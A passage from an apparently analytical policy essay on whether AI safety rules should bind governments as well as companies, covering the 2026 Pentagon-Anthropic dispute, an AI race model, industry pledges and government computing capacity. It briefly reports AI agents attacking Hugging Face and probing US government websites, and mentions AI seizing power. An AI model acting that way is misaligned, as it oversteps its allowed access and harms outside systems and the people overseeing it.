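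At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised the same concerns. His January order covers every AI contract, so Google, OpenAI and xAI have presumably accepted the "any lawful use" clause in some form. According to Vincent, models from OpenAI and xAI have replaced Claude on Maven, the military's Palantir-built system for intelligence and targeting.

OpenAI announced its classified deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. He said the Pentagon already reflected these principles in law and policy. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the deal's technical safeguards "safety theater".

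The two men were competing for the same business, so neither is a neutral judge. But their companies' positions differ in an important way, because Anthropic wanted its limits to apply even where the law allowed the use. A clause that repeats current law or Pentagon policy gives the customer little to object to, but it may protect very little if the law has gaps or the policy changes.

Employees of two competitors, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to the docket in Clearinghouse. Engineers with scarce skills have some influence over what their employers will build, but in this case they did not stop either company from working with the Pentagon.

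### A company's rule and a legal duty

No statute required Anthropic to forbid autonomous warfare or mass surveillance. The dispute therefore tested whether a company can impose its own conditions on a state. It is only indirect evidence about whether legal duties attached to a product still apply when a state acquires it.

A customer can avoid a company's own rules by changing supplier, as the Pentagon did. If a law imposes the same duty on every supplier, the customer has to build its own model or find a developer outside the law's reach to avoid it. A company can also give up its own rules in negotiations, as Anthropic did with most of its restrictions, but it can't waive the requirements of a statute.

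Limits set by a company and limits set by Congress also differ in legitimacy. The America First Policy Institute filed the only brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit before the ruling. It argues that a company can refuse the government's business but can't embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This is a reasonable objection to letting executives decide how a country fights, but it has much less force against limits that Congress passes.

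The D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law could still matter where a statute requires developers to train their models to refuse certain requests. If motive is irrelevant, that training might also count as "manipulating" the product. The Pentagon would gain little by excluding one developer if all its competitors had to train their models to refuse the same requests. But it could single out a company that interpreted the duty strictly, and so encourage the others to interpret it loosely.

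### How a government can press its suppliers

Purchasing terms are the simplest way for a government to influence a supplier, and they can affect a model's design as well as its permitted uses. Another Intercept article on the same contracts, which Biddle links to, reports that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for AI that would rarely refuse a request. A developer that accepts a term like that has to train the government version differently, regardless of what its safety framework requires for the public version.

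Excluding one company also puts pressure on others. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic told the district court that if the original measures returned, its revenue from defence contractors and related customers would fall by 50 to 100 percent, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. The government did not rebut the estimate. Most of that harm would come from the ban on dealings with contractors, which Lin struck down, so an ordinary exclusion should cost much less.

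The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept contracts for national defence and fulfil them ahead of other orders. It is less clear whether he could use it to remove a supplier's restrictions. The government could argue that it only wanted the existing Claude without two contract clauses, which would be easier to defend than demanding that Anthropic train a new model with fewer safeguards. The Act also protects companies from damages and penalties for complying with an order, so it could free a supplier from a state safety law that conflicted with the order.

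Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* notes that President Biden used the Act to make AI companies disclose information, which Republicans and industry considered an overreach. Trump had not invoked the Act by the summer of 2026.

Export controls directly affect a developer's commercial business because the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company supplies certain technology to foreign customers. In June 2026 the department imposed such controls on Anthropic's models. According to Axios, the controls followed a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to bypass its safeguards. The government and the industry had not agreed how serious a jailbreak had to be before officials should act, and one source thought a common standard might have prevented the controls. Anthropic later released its newest model widely, after the government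 had signalled its approval.

Axios attributes the export controls to the jailbreak and doesn't connect them with the Pentagon dispute. The controls show that the executive can restrict a model on safety grounds without a new statute. But supplying a model to the US armed forces is not an export when the company is American, so this power wouldn't cover a military copy with the same flaw. The Pentagon would have to decide for itself whether to stop using the model.

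### Duties that outlast the sale

If a developer would still owe a duty after the Pentagon cancelled its contract, the duty doesn't depend on the customer and so also applies when the developer supplies the military. Such duties include testing the base model for catastrophic risks, protecting the developer's own copies from theft and publishing a report on the version it sells to the public. They also cover many of the precautions that the accident argument supports during training, at least while the military model is closely related to a commercial one.

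The duties that depend on the Pentagon's consent mostly apply after the model is delivered. The Pentagon decides whether to test the model for its real military uses, report incidents to the developer, protect its own copy and install a safer replacement. It can also use a contract to remove the developer's duty to publish a report on the government version. Limits on use depend almost entirely on the Pentagon's consent, because a developer that can't see the prompts can't tell whether those limits have been broken. Rules on suppliers are therefore weakest against the dangers in the power argument, such as domestic surveillance.

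Congress could make some of these duties depend less on the customer. It could require every federal contract for a frontier model to have incidents reported to the developer through staff with security clearances, and set a deadline for replacing any model known to have a dangerous flaw. But this would place a duty on the Pentagon itself, which regulating suppliers was supposed to make unnecessary.

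## Whether binding only firms gives exempt projects an advantage

Duties on suppliers help a military customer only while it buys from those suppliers. A government that found the rules slow or expensive could have the same work done where they don't apply, in its own laboratories or by a contractor that serves only the defence ministry. Opponents of binding only firms fear that the dangerous research would then continue with fewer legal duties and fewer outsiders able to see it.

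Someone who shares this fear might want the legislature to bind the state as well, or to bind nobody. Both positions depend on one-sided rules giving exempt projects a real advantage, which could happen in three ways.

Work and staff could move from firms to the home government. An engineer frustrated by testing requirements could take a job at a weapons laboratory, or a ministry could take over a project that a firm had paused. A company could also keep its staff and do its riskiest experiments under a defence contract. Both the EU AI Act and SB 53 leave some room for this.

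The home government could also speed up its own projects to stay ahead of foreign states if it believes that domestic rules are slowing its companies. But a government that fears a rival may do this even if its companies face no rules, so a speed-up alone doesn't show that the rules caused it.

Companies can also cite the race with other countries to resist regulation. If they succeed, the rules become weaker or never pass, even though no research moves. The state's exemption strengthens their argument, since they can point to projects at home and abroad that would not have the same duties.

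### The race model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of this kind of contest, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The chance of disaster is 1 − s, where s is the winner's level of safety, regardless of what precautions the losers took.

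A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is 1 or more,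 every team chooses complete safety.

With two teams, µ = 1 and maximum enmity, the formula gives a 50% chance of disaster. That chance rises to 80% with five teams, and falls to zero with two teams and half the enmity.

Information makes the race more dangerous. If each of the two hostile teams learns its own capability, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to skip precautions. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety can be no higher than its lead divided by e, so a narrow lead allows little safety. If the leader were any safer, the second team would gain by dropping its own precautions and overtaking.

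Contrary to expectation, adding teams can also reduce the danger if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

The finding about information is a problem for the many AI laws that require developers to disclose what their models can do. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also keep rivals from building the trust that would reduce enmity, so the finding does not necessarily favour secret state projects.

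### A worked example with an exempt state project

The 2013 model has no regulator and no exemptions. The following illustration adds both to a simplified version of the model, uses invented numbers, and assumes the firm does exactly what the law requires.

The firm has capability 1.0 and must keep its safety at 0.5, so its score, capability minus safety, is 0.5. A state project has capability 0.6 and no legal duties. If the state project keeps its safety just under 0.1, it scores just over 0.5 and wins, and the chance of disaster is just over 0.9. If the law instead required both to keep safety at 0.5, the state project would score only 0.1. The firm would win, and the chance of disaster would be 0.5.

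Now suppose the state project has capability 0.4. Even with no precautions, it would score 0.4 and lose to the firm, so the exemption does not change who wins.

| State project's capability | Chance of disaster if the state is exempt | Chance of disaster if the law binds both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Just over 0.6 (state wins) | 0.5 (firm wins) |
| 0.6 | Just over 0.9 (state wins) | 0.5 (firm wins) |
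| 0.4 | 0.5 (firm wins) | 0.5 (firm wins) |

The exemption matters when the capability gap is smaller than the safety effort the law requires of the firm. Stricter rules on firms therefore mean more exempt projects could overtake them. The exemption does most harm when the state project can only just win, because it must give up nearly all its precautions to do so. A stronger state project, such as the one with capability 0.9, can win and still keep some of them.

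A state that could win might prefer to let the firm win. Under the paper's scoring, winning with safety just under 0.1 is worth slightly less than 0.1 to the state, while letting the firm win is worth 0.5 × (1 − e). Racing is the better choice only if e is above 0.8, meaning the state sees the firm's success as nearly as bad as a disaster. In general, racing is better only if the gap is smaller than e times the required safety.

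A defence ministry is unlikely to feel that way about a domestic company whose products it can buy. A hostile foreign government might, and it is the rival with the strongest motive to cut corners. But California's law doesn't apply to that government's laboratories, and ending the domestic exemption for the Pentagon wouldn't change that.

The model's results are also mixed on whether a one-sided rule is worse than no rule. With maximum enmity and public capabilities, an unregulated firm would keep its safety equal to its lead. Against a state project with a capability of 0.6, the firm's safety would be 0.4 and the disaster risk 0.6, so binding the firm alone would increase the risk. Against a state project at 0.9, the unregulated firm's safety would be only 0.1 and the risk 0.9. Binding the firm alone would then reduce the risk to just over 0.6, because it would take one competitor out of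 a close race.

### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues note that their model simplifies by assuming that all teams have the same level of enmity, that no team is partly informed, and that teams go straight to the equilibrium without reacting to each other over time.

A bigger problem for analyzing exemptions is the assumption that each team's capability is fixed and independent of the others'. Armed forces currently get their best models from firms, so a rule that slowed the firms would also slow the state. But if staff moved from a firm to a state project, the firm would lose capability as the state gained it, and the gap between them would shrink.

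Precautions sometimes slow AI development, though the model assumes they always do. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of testing in order to keep releases on schedule. But protecting an AI system from theft can preserve a lead, and a system that follows instructions is more useful to an army than one that ignores them.

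In the model, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, and only by accident. But in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during ordinary development, before anyone had won the race. The model also leaves out the danger that the winner controls its AI perfectly and uses it to seize power.

Finally, the teams in the model lose everything in a disaster, so they have a strong reason to be careful even without a law. A real company pays for only part of the damage it causes, which is one of the main reasons for regulating it. The model therefore probably understates the benefits of rules on firms.

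### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026, leading companies promised to slow down while governments remained free to continue. This showed how one government reacted when its companies proposed restraint, but the promises were voluntary, so it did not test binding rules.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He worried that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that a more capable group of agents could do far more damage than the one that attacked Hugging Face. He proposed that frontier companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

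Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. According to Lau and colleagues, Sam Altman of OpenAI matched that commitment the same day, while Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay without promising anything similar. Neither commitment covers a government's own project. Coordination between states could eventually cover one, but it was only a proposal for diplomacy.

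Companies may also need the government's help to agree on limits, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Within days of the essay, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating a slowdown. Earlier in the year, senators had tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

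On 25 September OpenAI went further and paused training of its latest models, its second pause in three months. It had just disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways while searching federal government websites. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The pause may have delayed future models for the Pentagon, but it did not limit what a federal laboratory could train.

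### The White House accord

Four days later President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It must also bring in an independent assessor and set up an independent board committee to oversee all of this.

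Trump signed the document as president, but the duties it describes apply to companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A federal laboratory could follow most of these duties, since it can monitor its models and hire assessors, though a government department has no board of directors. The text quoted by Free Press Journal gives no equivalent duties for the government.

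Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He didn't say who would sit on it, and it is unclear whether it would examine the government's own tools. On the day of the accord, his administration launched an AI service to help the public deal with federal agencies. Trump said that "in theory" nobody could hack the service, but offered no evidence.

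### Did the work move to the government?

There is no documented case of a US government project taking over work that the companies slowed or paused in September. Neither Condon nor Lau and colleagues mention an agency hiring the affected researchers or continuing a suspended training run. This is only weak evidence that no project did so, because the pause was recent and the government would not announce a classified project. It is also unclear whether an agency could have continued the work without the companies' models and chips. That depends on how much frontier AI governments can build on their own computers.

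The government's dealings with Anthropic are more informative because they show what agencies did when a supplier became a problem. The Pentagon moved most of its classified work from Anthropic to other companies. If the Pentagon had a comparable model of its own, it didn't use that model as the main replacement.

Some agencies wanted to keep Anthropic's models despite the dispute. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that in mid-July the Air Force told contractors by letter to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September. Within a month the contractors learned they could disregard the letter for the time being. Senior officials at the National Security Agency had argued that finding and fixing weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems would be much harder without Anthropic's Mythos model. The agency was also testing whether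 Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks.

These decisions suggest that the gap between companies and the US government was large in 2026, but they don't show how large, and a secret project could be stronger than its agency admits. If the gap is large, moderate duties on firms would not put a government laboratory ahead. Work could still move into exempt contracts at the same companies, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

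### Washington's race with China

Trump rejected a national slowdown. He had called AI safety warnings a "hoax" earlier in September, and on the 19th he promised that his administration would "not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. He also announced an "AI Force" and said he would appoint an official to oversee AI development. Condon reports that after OpenAI's pause, Trump told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was "leading China by a lot" and meant to stay ahead.

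The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, took a similar view. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports that he publicly dismissed a former Anthropic researcher's warning that AI could kill everyone. He said markets, cooperation within the industry and engagement with the government could reduce the dangers, according to Yang's (杨) Chinese-language report of the speech, *五角大楼高官驳斥Anthropic研究员“AI消灭人类*.

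The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael later threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against AI firms that didn't cooperate with the government. The administration was willing to restrict companies but offered no matching restraint on its own projects.

The timing suggests that rules on companies did not cause this attitude. In May 2023, *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (Demarest, 2023) reported that John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, answered "No" to calls for a six-month halt. California had not yet passed SB 53, and Congress had imposed no comparable duties on frontier developers. In September 2026 the federal government still had no such statute, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. The Pentagon's competitive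 motive would probably survive the repeal of binding rules, since it existed before them.

Competition with China may not be the only reason for Trump's position. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president, and the administration was defending new data centres against local opposition before the midterm elections. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month found that 55% of respondents thought slowing AI development would be good. These facts don't show which motive mattered most, but they are a reason to doubt that every reference to China explains how officials made their decisions.

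It is also unclear whether the pledges made the government speed up. The documented response is an objection to slowing down, with no new state project to make up for the companies' restraint. In late September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, but no evidence connects that plan with the companies' pledges, and a new command could operate weapons without training any frontier model.

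### What is known about China

China's leaders have also made AI a matter of national competition. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. It called for military and civilian organisations to share AI research and technology, so the Chinese government, like the American one, expects commercial progress to help its armed forces.

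In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted Meta's openly available Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool intended for military intelligence. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had little way to enforce them once anyone could download the model. The case doesn't show that the tool entered service, but it does show that a state can benefit from a foreign firm's work without hiring its staff or building a frontier model itself.

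China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover only services offered to the public, so Chinese law leaves the state as free as most Western laws do. Far less is publicly known about any internal rules a Chinese military laboratory might follow, or about whether the state trains large models in secret. Beijing can't easily prove to worried American officials that it has no hidden project, even though there is no public proof of one.

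When Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, he agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate safety efforts. The two governments could do that without slowing any project, and a warning about an accident would help both sides even while they race. Limiting the projects themselves would be harder, because each side might not be able to check whether the other was complying.

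### How companies use the race, and Abiri's reply

Lobbying is the channel with the clearest written record. In March 2025, when the White House was preparing an AI plan, OpenAI warned it of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wrote of a "global AI competition" in which policy decisions would determine the outcome. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes both as examples of a wider argument that safety rules endanger national security. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on AI regulation by US states, but it did not become law. The ban's supporters warned that without it the country could lose to China.

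Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, made the same argument against that year's proposal to slow down. But companies don't always use the race to oppose rules. In a follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and proposed legislation with outside evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He wanted the United States to slow down without losing its lead, partly by keeping export controls on China. In the race model's terms, he wanted to use some of the lead for safety while making it harder for the rival to catch up.

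Abiri calls the opposite view the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country gains more security by developing AI a little sooner than by making AI safer through oversight. He doesn't dispute that countries compete, but he argues that giving up regulation wouldn't make a country safer even if security were its only goal, because the strategy relies on three false assumptions.

Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, which is evidence against the claim that deregulation produces a lasting lead. Accepting permanent danger for such a temporary advantage would be a bad bargain. Abiri's figures compare the countries' models, most of which come from companies, so they don't measure how close either government's own laboratories are to the frontier.

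The shrinking gap also supports the case made by Abiri's opponents. In the worked example, an exempt competitor can overtake a regulated firm only if it is close behind. If Chinese developers are close behind American ones, strict duties on American firms make them more likely to lose first place. Abiri can reply that first place matters little if everyone else catches up within months, but that reply is weaker if a short lead could be decisive, for instance because AI was rapidly improving its own successors.

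Another assumption is that regulation slows innovation substantially. Abiri argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that companies report benefits from well-designed governance. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation, including a review that found its effects on competitiveness generally small. This research better supports the modest claim that good rules need not hurt competitiveness much than the claim that AI rules speed companies up. China offers a rough comparison, because its companies narrowed the gap after the 2023 measures took effect. However, those measures deal largely with content and may burden companies less than testing a frontier model for loss of control would.

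Even the modest claim would change the worked example. If only half of the firm's safety effort slowed it down, the firm would score 0.75 with safety still at 0.5, and a state project with capability 0.6 could no longer win by abandoning its precautions. Legislators can therefore reduce the exemption's effect by choosing duties that take little time, even if they can't get the state to accept the same duties.

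The last assumption is that moving faster without safeguards makes a country more secure overall. Abiri expects deregulation to bring more cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, easier access to biological weapons later, and eventually AI systems that nobody can control. He is arguing against deregulating companies, so his argument doesn't settle whether a legislature should bind its own defence ministry, but much of it also applies to an exempt laboratory. If the laboratory saved time by neglecting security and a foreign intelligence service stole its model's parameters, the theft would give its rival the lead that the laboratory was trying to protect.

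## How much frontier AI governments can build on their own computers

An exempt government project can overtake regulated firms only if it has enough computing power to come close to them. The US government would have had little trouble doing this in 2019, when it owned the world's leading AI supercomputer, Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. By March 2025 the leader was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, with more than 50 times Summit's performance.

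### Who owns the chips

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) gathered data on about 500 machines that appeared between 2019 and early 2025. They estimate that companies' share of total performance rose from under 40% to about 80%, while the share held by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The rest belonged to joint projects.

The dataset lists machines found through automated web searches, company announcements and the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers that owners enter voluntarily, each checked by hand. Many companies don't enter the Top500 because the test ties up expensive machines, and Chinese owners stopped entering in 2022. As a result, the dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity.

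Pilz and colleagues think they missed far more company machines than government ones, since governments usually publicise theirs. The true public share in 2025 was therefore probably below 15%. If the dataset included every public machine, the share would be only 1.5 to 3%, because the real total is five to ten times the recorded one. Any secret government clusters would raise that share.

Epoch AI's more recent *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns AI chips by combining chipmakers' sales figures with analysts' estimates and press reports. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total by Epoch AI's count, up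 from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI doesn't count governments separately. Their chips are included in the remaining 29%, along with those of Chinese companies, universities and smaller cloud providers.

A secret cluster could easily escape these counts. One with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be half a percent of the world total, well within the margin of error. Epoch AI also tracks individual sites. It finds them through announcements, news, databases and social media, then studies them using satellite images and building permits. A cluster on a military base might have no public permit, and one inside a commercial data centre would look like any other customer's. But the largest company sites draw about a gigawatt, more than the city of San Diego uses on average, and a government would find it hard to hide a site that size.

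### Government machines and company clusters

The largest public AI supercomputer that Pilz and colleagues found was El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. It had the performance of about 44,000 H100s, or 22% of that of Colossus. Company sites have since grown much larger. Epoch AI recorded 760,000 H100-equivalents at Meta's Prometheus site in May 2026 and projected 1.1 million for Colossus 2 by July. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since 2024.

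The newest US government machine is Lux, at Oak Ridge, which has just over 4,000 AMD chips. OLCF, the Oak Ridge centre that runs it, gives its peak speed for AI training as 20 exaflops, or 20 × 10^18 operations per second. That is about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

The table shows how long each machine would need for a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly the size of Grok 4's. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second. The calculation assumes, as Pilz and colleagues do, that training achieves 40% of peak speed. At that rate, El Capitan would do about 1.8 × 10^19 operations per second and finish in 2.8 × 10^7 seconds, or 11 months.

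| Machine | Operator | H100-equivalents | Power for computing | Time for 5 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | US government laboratory | 10,000 | About 8 MW (estimate) | 4 years |
| JUPITER | German public research centre | 24,000 | About 16 MW | 20 months |
| El Capitan | US nuclear weapons laboratory | 44,000 | About 30 MW | 11 months |
| Horinger | Huawei | 81,000 | 170 MW | 6 months |
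| Solstice (planned) | US government laboratory with firms | About 250,000 | About 175 MW (estimate) | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1.1 million (projected) | 946 MW | 2 weeks |

The power figure for Colossus 2 comes from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), whose estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The Solstice figures assume each Solstice chip equals about 2.5 H100s.

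These times are optimistic for the public machines, because each run would need the whole machine. El Capitan is mainly used to simulate nuclear weapons, and that work would have to stop for most of a year. The developers would also need computing time for experiments. Even so, El Capitan could pass California's threshold of 10^26 operations in a little over two months. The US government has enough hardware to train a model that would trigger legal duties if a company trained it, though probably not one that would still be at the frontier when it was finished.

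### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025, is the largest civilian programme for government AI in the United States. The order compared it to the Manhattan Project and put the Department of Energy in charge. It directed the department to build a platform to train scientific models on federal data and create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The department had 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific problem. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes the wider aim as doubling the productivity of American science within a decade.

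The platform mostly connects things the government already has. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) lists its parts as supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets. Several new machines will join it. AMD expected Lux to be the first in operation, with funded projects starting in October 2026. A larger machine, Discovery, should follow in 2028, and the two will cost more than $1 billion in public and private money, according to TechInformed's *US Department of Energy and AMD to deploy two AI supercomputers*.

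The biggest planned machine is Solstice, which would have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) describes it as the largest AI supercomputer in the department's laboratories. Argonne National Laboratory said a smaller machine there, Equinox, with 10,000 of the same chips, was due in 2026. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, noted that it was unclear who would pay for Solstice, where it would be built or what research it was for. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Argonne was still asking industry for ideas about a 100,000-chip centre that private investors would largely finance.

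Both chambers of Congress rejected the administration's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft for 2027 would allow about $468 million for Genesis work, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, but it is unclear how much of it is new money. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that the programme was "limited by funding". He disputes reports that his office has diverted funds from other research.

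Companies have filled part of the gap. In October 2026 the White House announced that 11 firms would provide $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson (2026), *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Researchers will mostly receive the firms' own products rather than cash. Microsoft's earlier contribution, for example, was worth $60 million, of which $40 million was cloud and AI credits spread over three years and the rest was engineering and other support (Burt (2026), *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*).

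A training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 350 million H100-hours. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is about $1 billion, twice the Senate's figure for a year of Genesis work. The companies' $2.4 billion is nominally more than enough, but some of that is software and access to finished models, and hundreds of research teams want a share.

By October the mission had 297 projects. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) lists 12 of the larger ones, which received $159 million in all, or about $13 million each. One team will build a detailed simulation of a fusion device called SPARC. Another will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold and use it to train models, and a third will design microchips that survive radiation and extreme cold. These are applied science projects, and none of the three aims to produce a general model to rival those of the leading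 companies, although the announcement calls the technology "Super Intelligence". The mission's work is not purely civilian, since its official challenges include designing weapons systems faster.

The most ambitious general effort is Genesis-Science-1, a model the Department of Energy commissioned from Arcee AI. Arcee secures the compute, prepares the data and trains the model, and government scientists judge the results. The department says it chose Arcee because the company had built a 400-billion-parameter model through a series of increasingly large training runs over six months. The Genesis Mission therefore mainly applies existing AI and trains specialised scientific models. There is no public evidence that it is training a frontier model.

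### Defence and intelligence data centres

Armed forces and intelligence agencies publish much less about their computers. The National Security Agency's data centre in Utah, which opened in 2014, has a power supply of about 65 megawatts. If the agency filled the centre with Blackwell chips, it could hold perhaps 70,000 H100-equivalents, more than El Capitan has. Nothing public indicates that the agency has done this. The two new machines for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, were still plans in the NNSA's July announcement, so they add nothing to current capacity.

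Much of the growth in secret computing is happening on company property. The CIA has bought cloud services from Amazon for more than a decade, and in 2022 the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI data centres for US government customers. The data centres, which Amazon will own, are planned to add about 1.3 gigawatts across its unclassified, secret and top secret services. That would be more power than any single site Epoch AI tracked a year later, though Amazon will spread it over several places.

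### Europe and China

European governments have capable research computers, but none close to the largest owned by a company. In early 2025 Pilz and colleagues counted 50,000 H100-equivalents in the European Union, public and private, against 850,000 in the United States. JUPITER, which opened in Germany that September, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and could perform more than 10^26 operations in four months if its scientific users gave up their time on it. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", which would be built with private partners and have about 100,000 advanced chips each. One of these could train a model of Grok 4's size in a few months.

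China is harder to assess. Pilz and colleagues found 110,000 H100-equivalents there, about 15% of the performance in their dataset. The largest state machine they describe, Sunway OceanLight, has 108,000 processors but is equivalent to only about 6,000 H100s, because its processors are not specialised for AI. China had 14 national supercomputing centres in 2023, according to Hanso's *More than Meets the AI* (2025), and a state programme called Eastern Data, Western Computing aimed for 300 exaflops of national capacity by 2025. That target is hard to convert into H100-equivalents because it is measured in a more precise number format than most AI training uses.

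The biggest Chinese AI sites that outsiders know of belong to companies. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates 81,000 H100-equivalents at a site in Inner Mongolia, and Alibaba's Zhangbei site has about 130,000. US export controls seriously limit supply by restricting both chips and the equipment to make them. In 2026 Huawei was on course to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A Chinese ministry that wanted a frontier model would probably have to take capacity from Alibaba or Huawei, which the Chinese state could do more easily than most Western governments. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China uses its compute without better information about the customers of chip sellers and cloud companies.

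### Staff, data and experience

A government with enough chips would still need people who know how to train models on them. In a large training run, some chips fail every day. Engineers also have to notice when the model stops learning properly, find out why and restart from a saved copy. They mostly learn this by doing it at smaller scales first, as Arcee did, and few people outside companies have had the chance.

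Governments also struggle to hire AI experts. Most US civil servants can't earn more than about $200,000 a year, while leading companies have offered top researchers many times that. The national laboratories have more freedom over pay because private contractors employ their staff, but they can't match those offers either. The Department of Energy is trying to train its own experts. Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, reports $96 million for early-career researchers and a new graduate fellowship. These programs will take years to produce experienced engineers.

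Governments hold data that no company can get, including scientific measurements, satellite images and intercepted messages, but Gil says it will take "a huge amount of effort" to prepare existing scientific datasets for AI. To train a general model, a ministry could collect text from the internet as companies do. It would have more trouble copying what companies have learned from hundreds of millions of users, or the large collections of practice tasks they use in the later stages of training.

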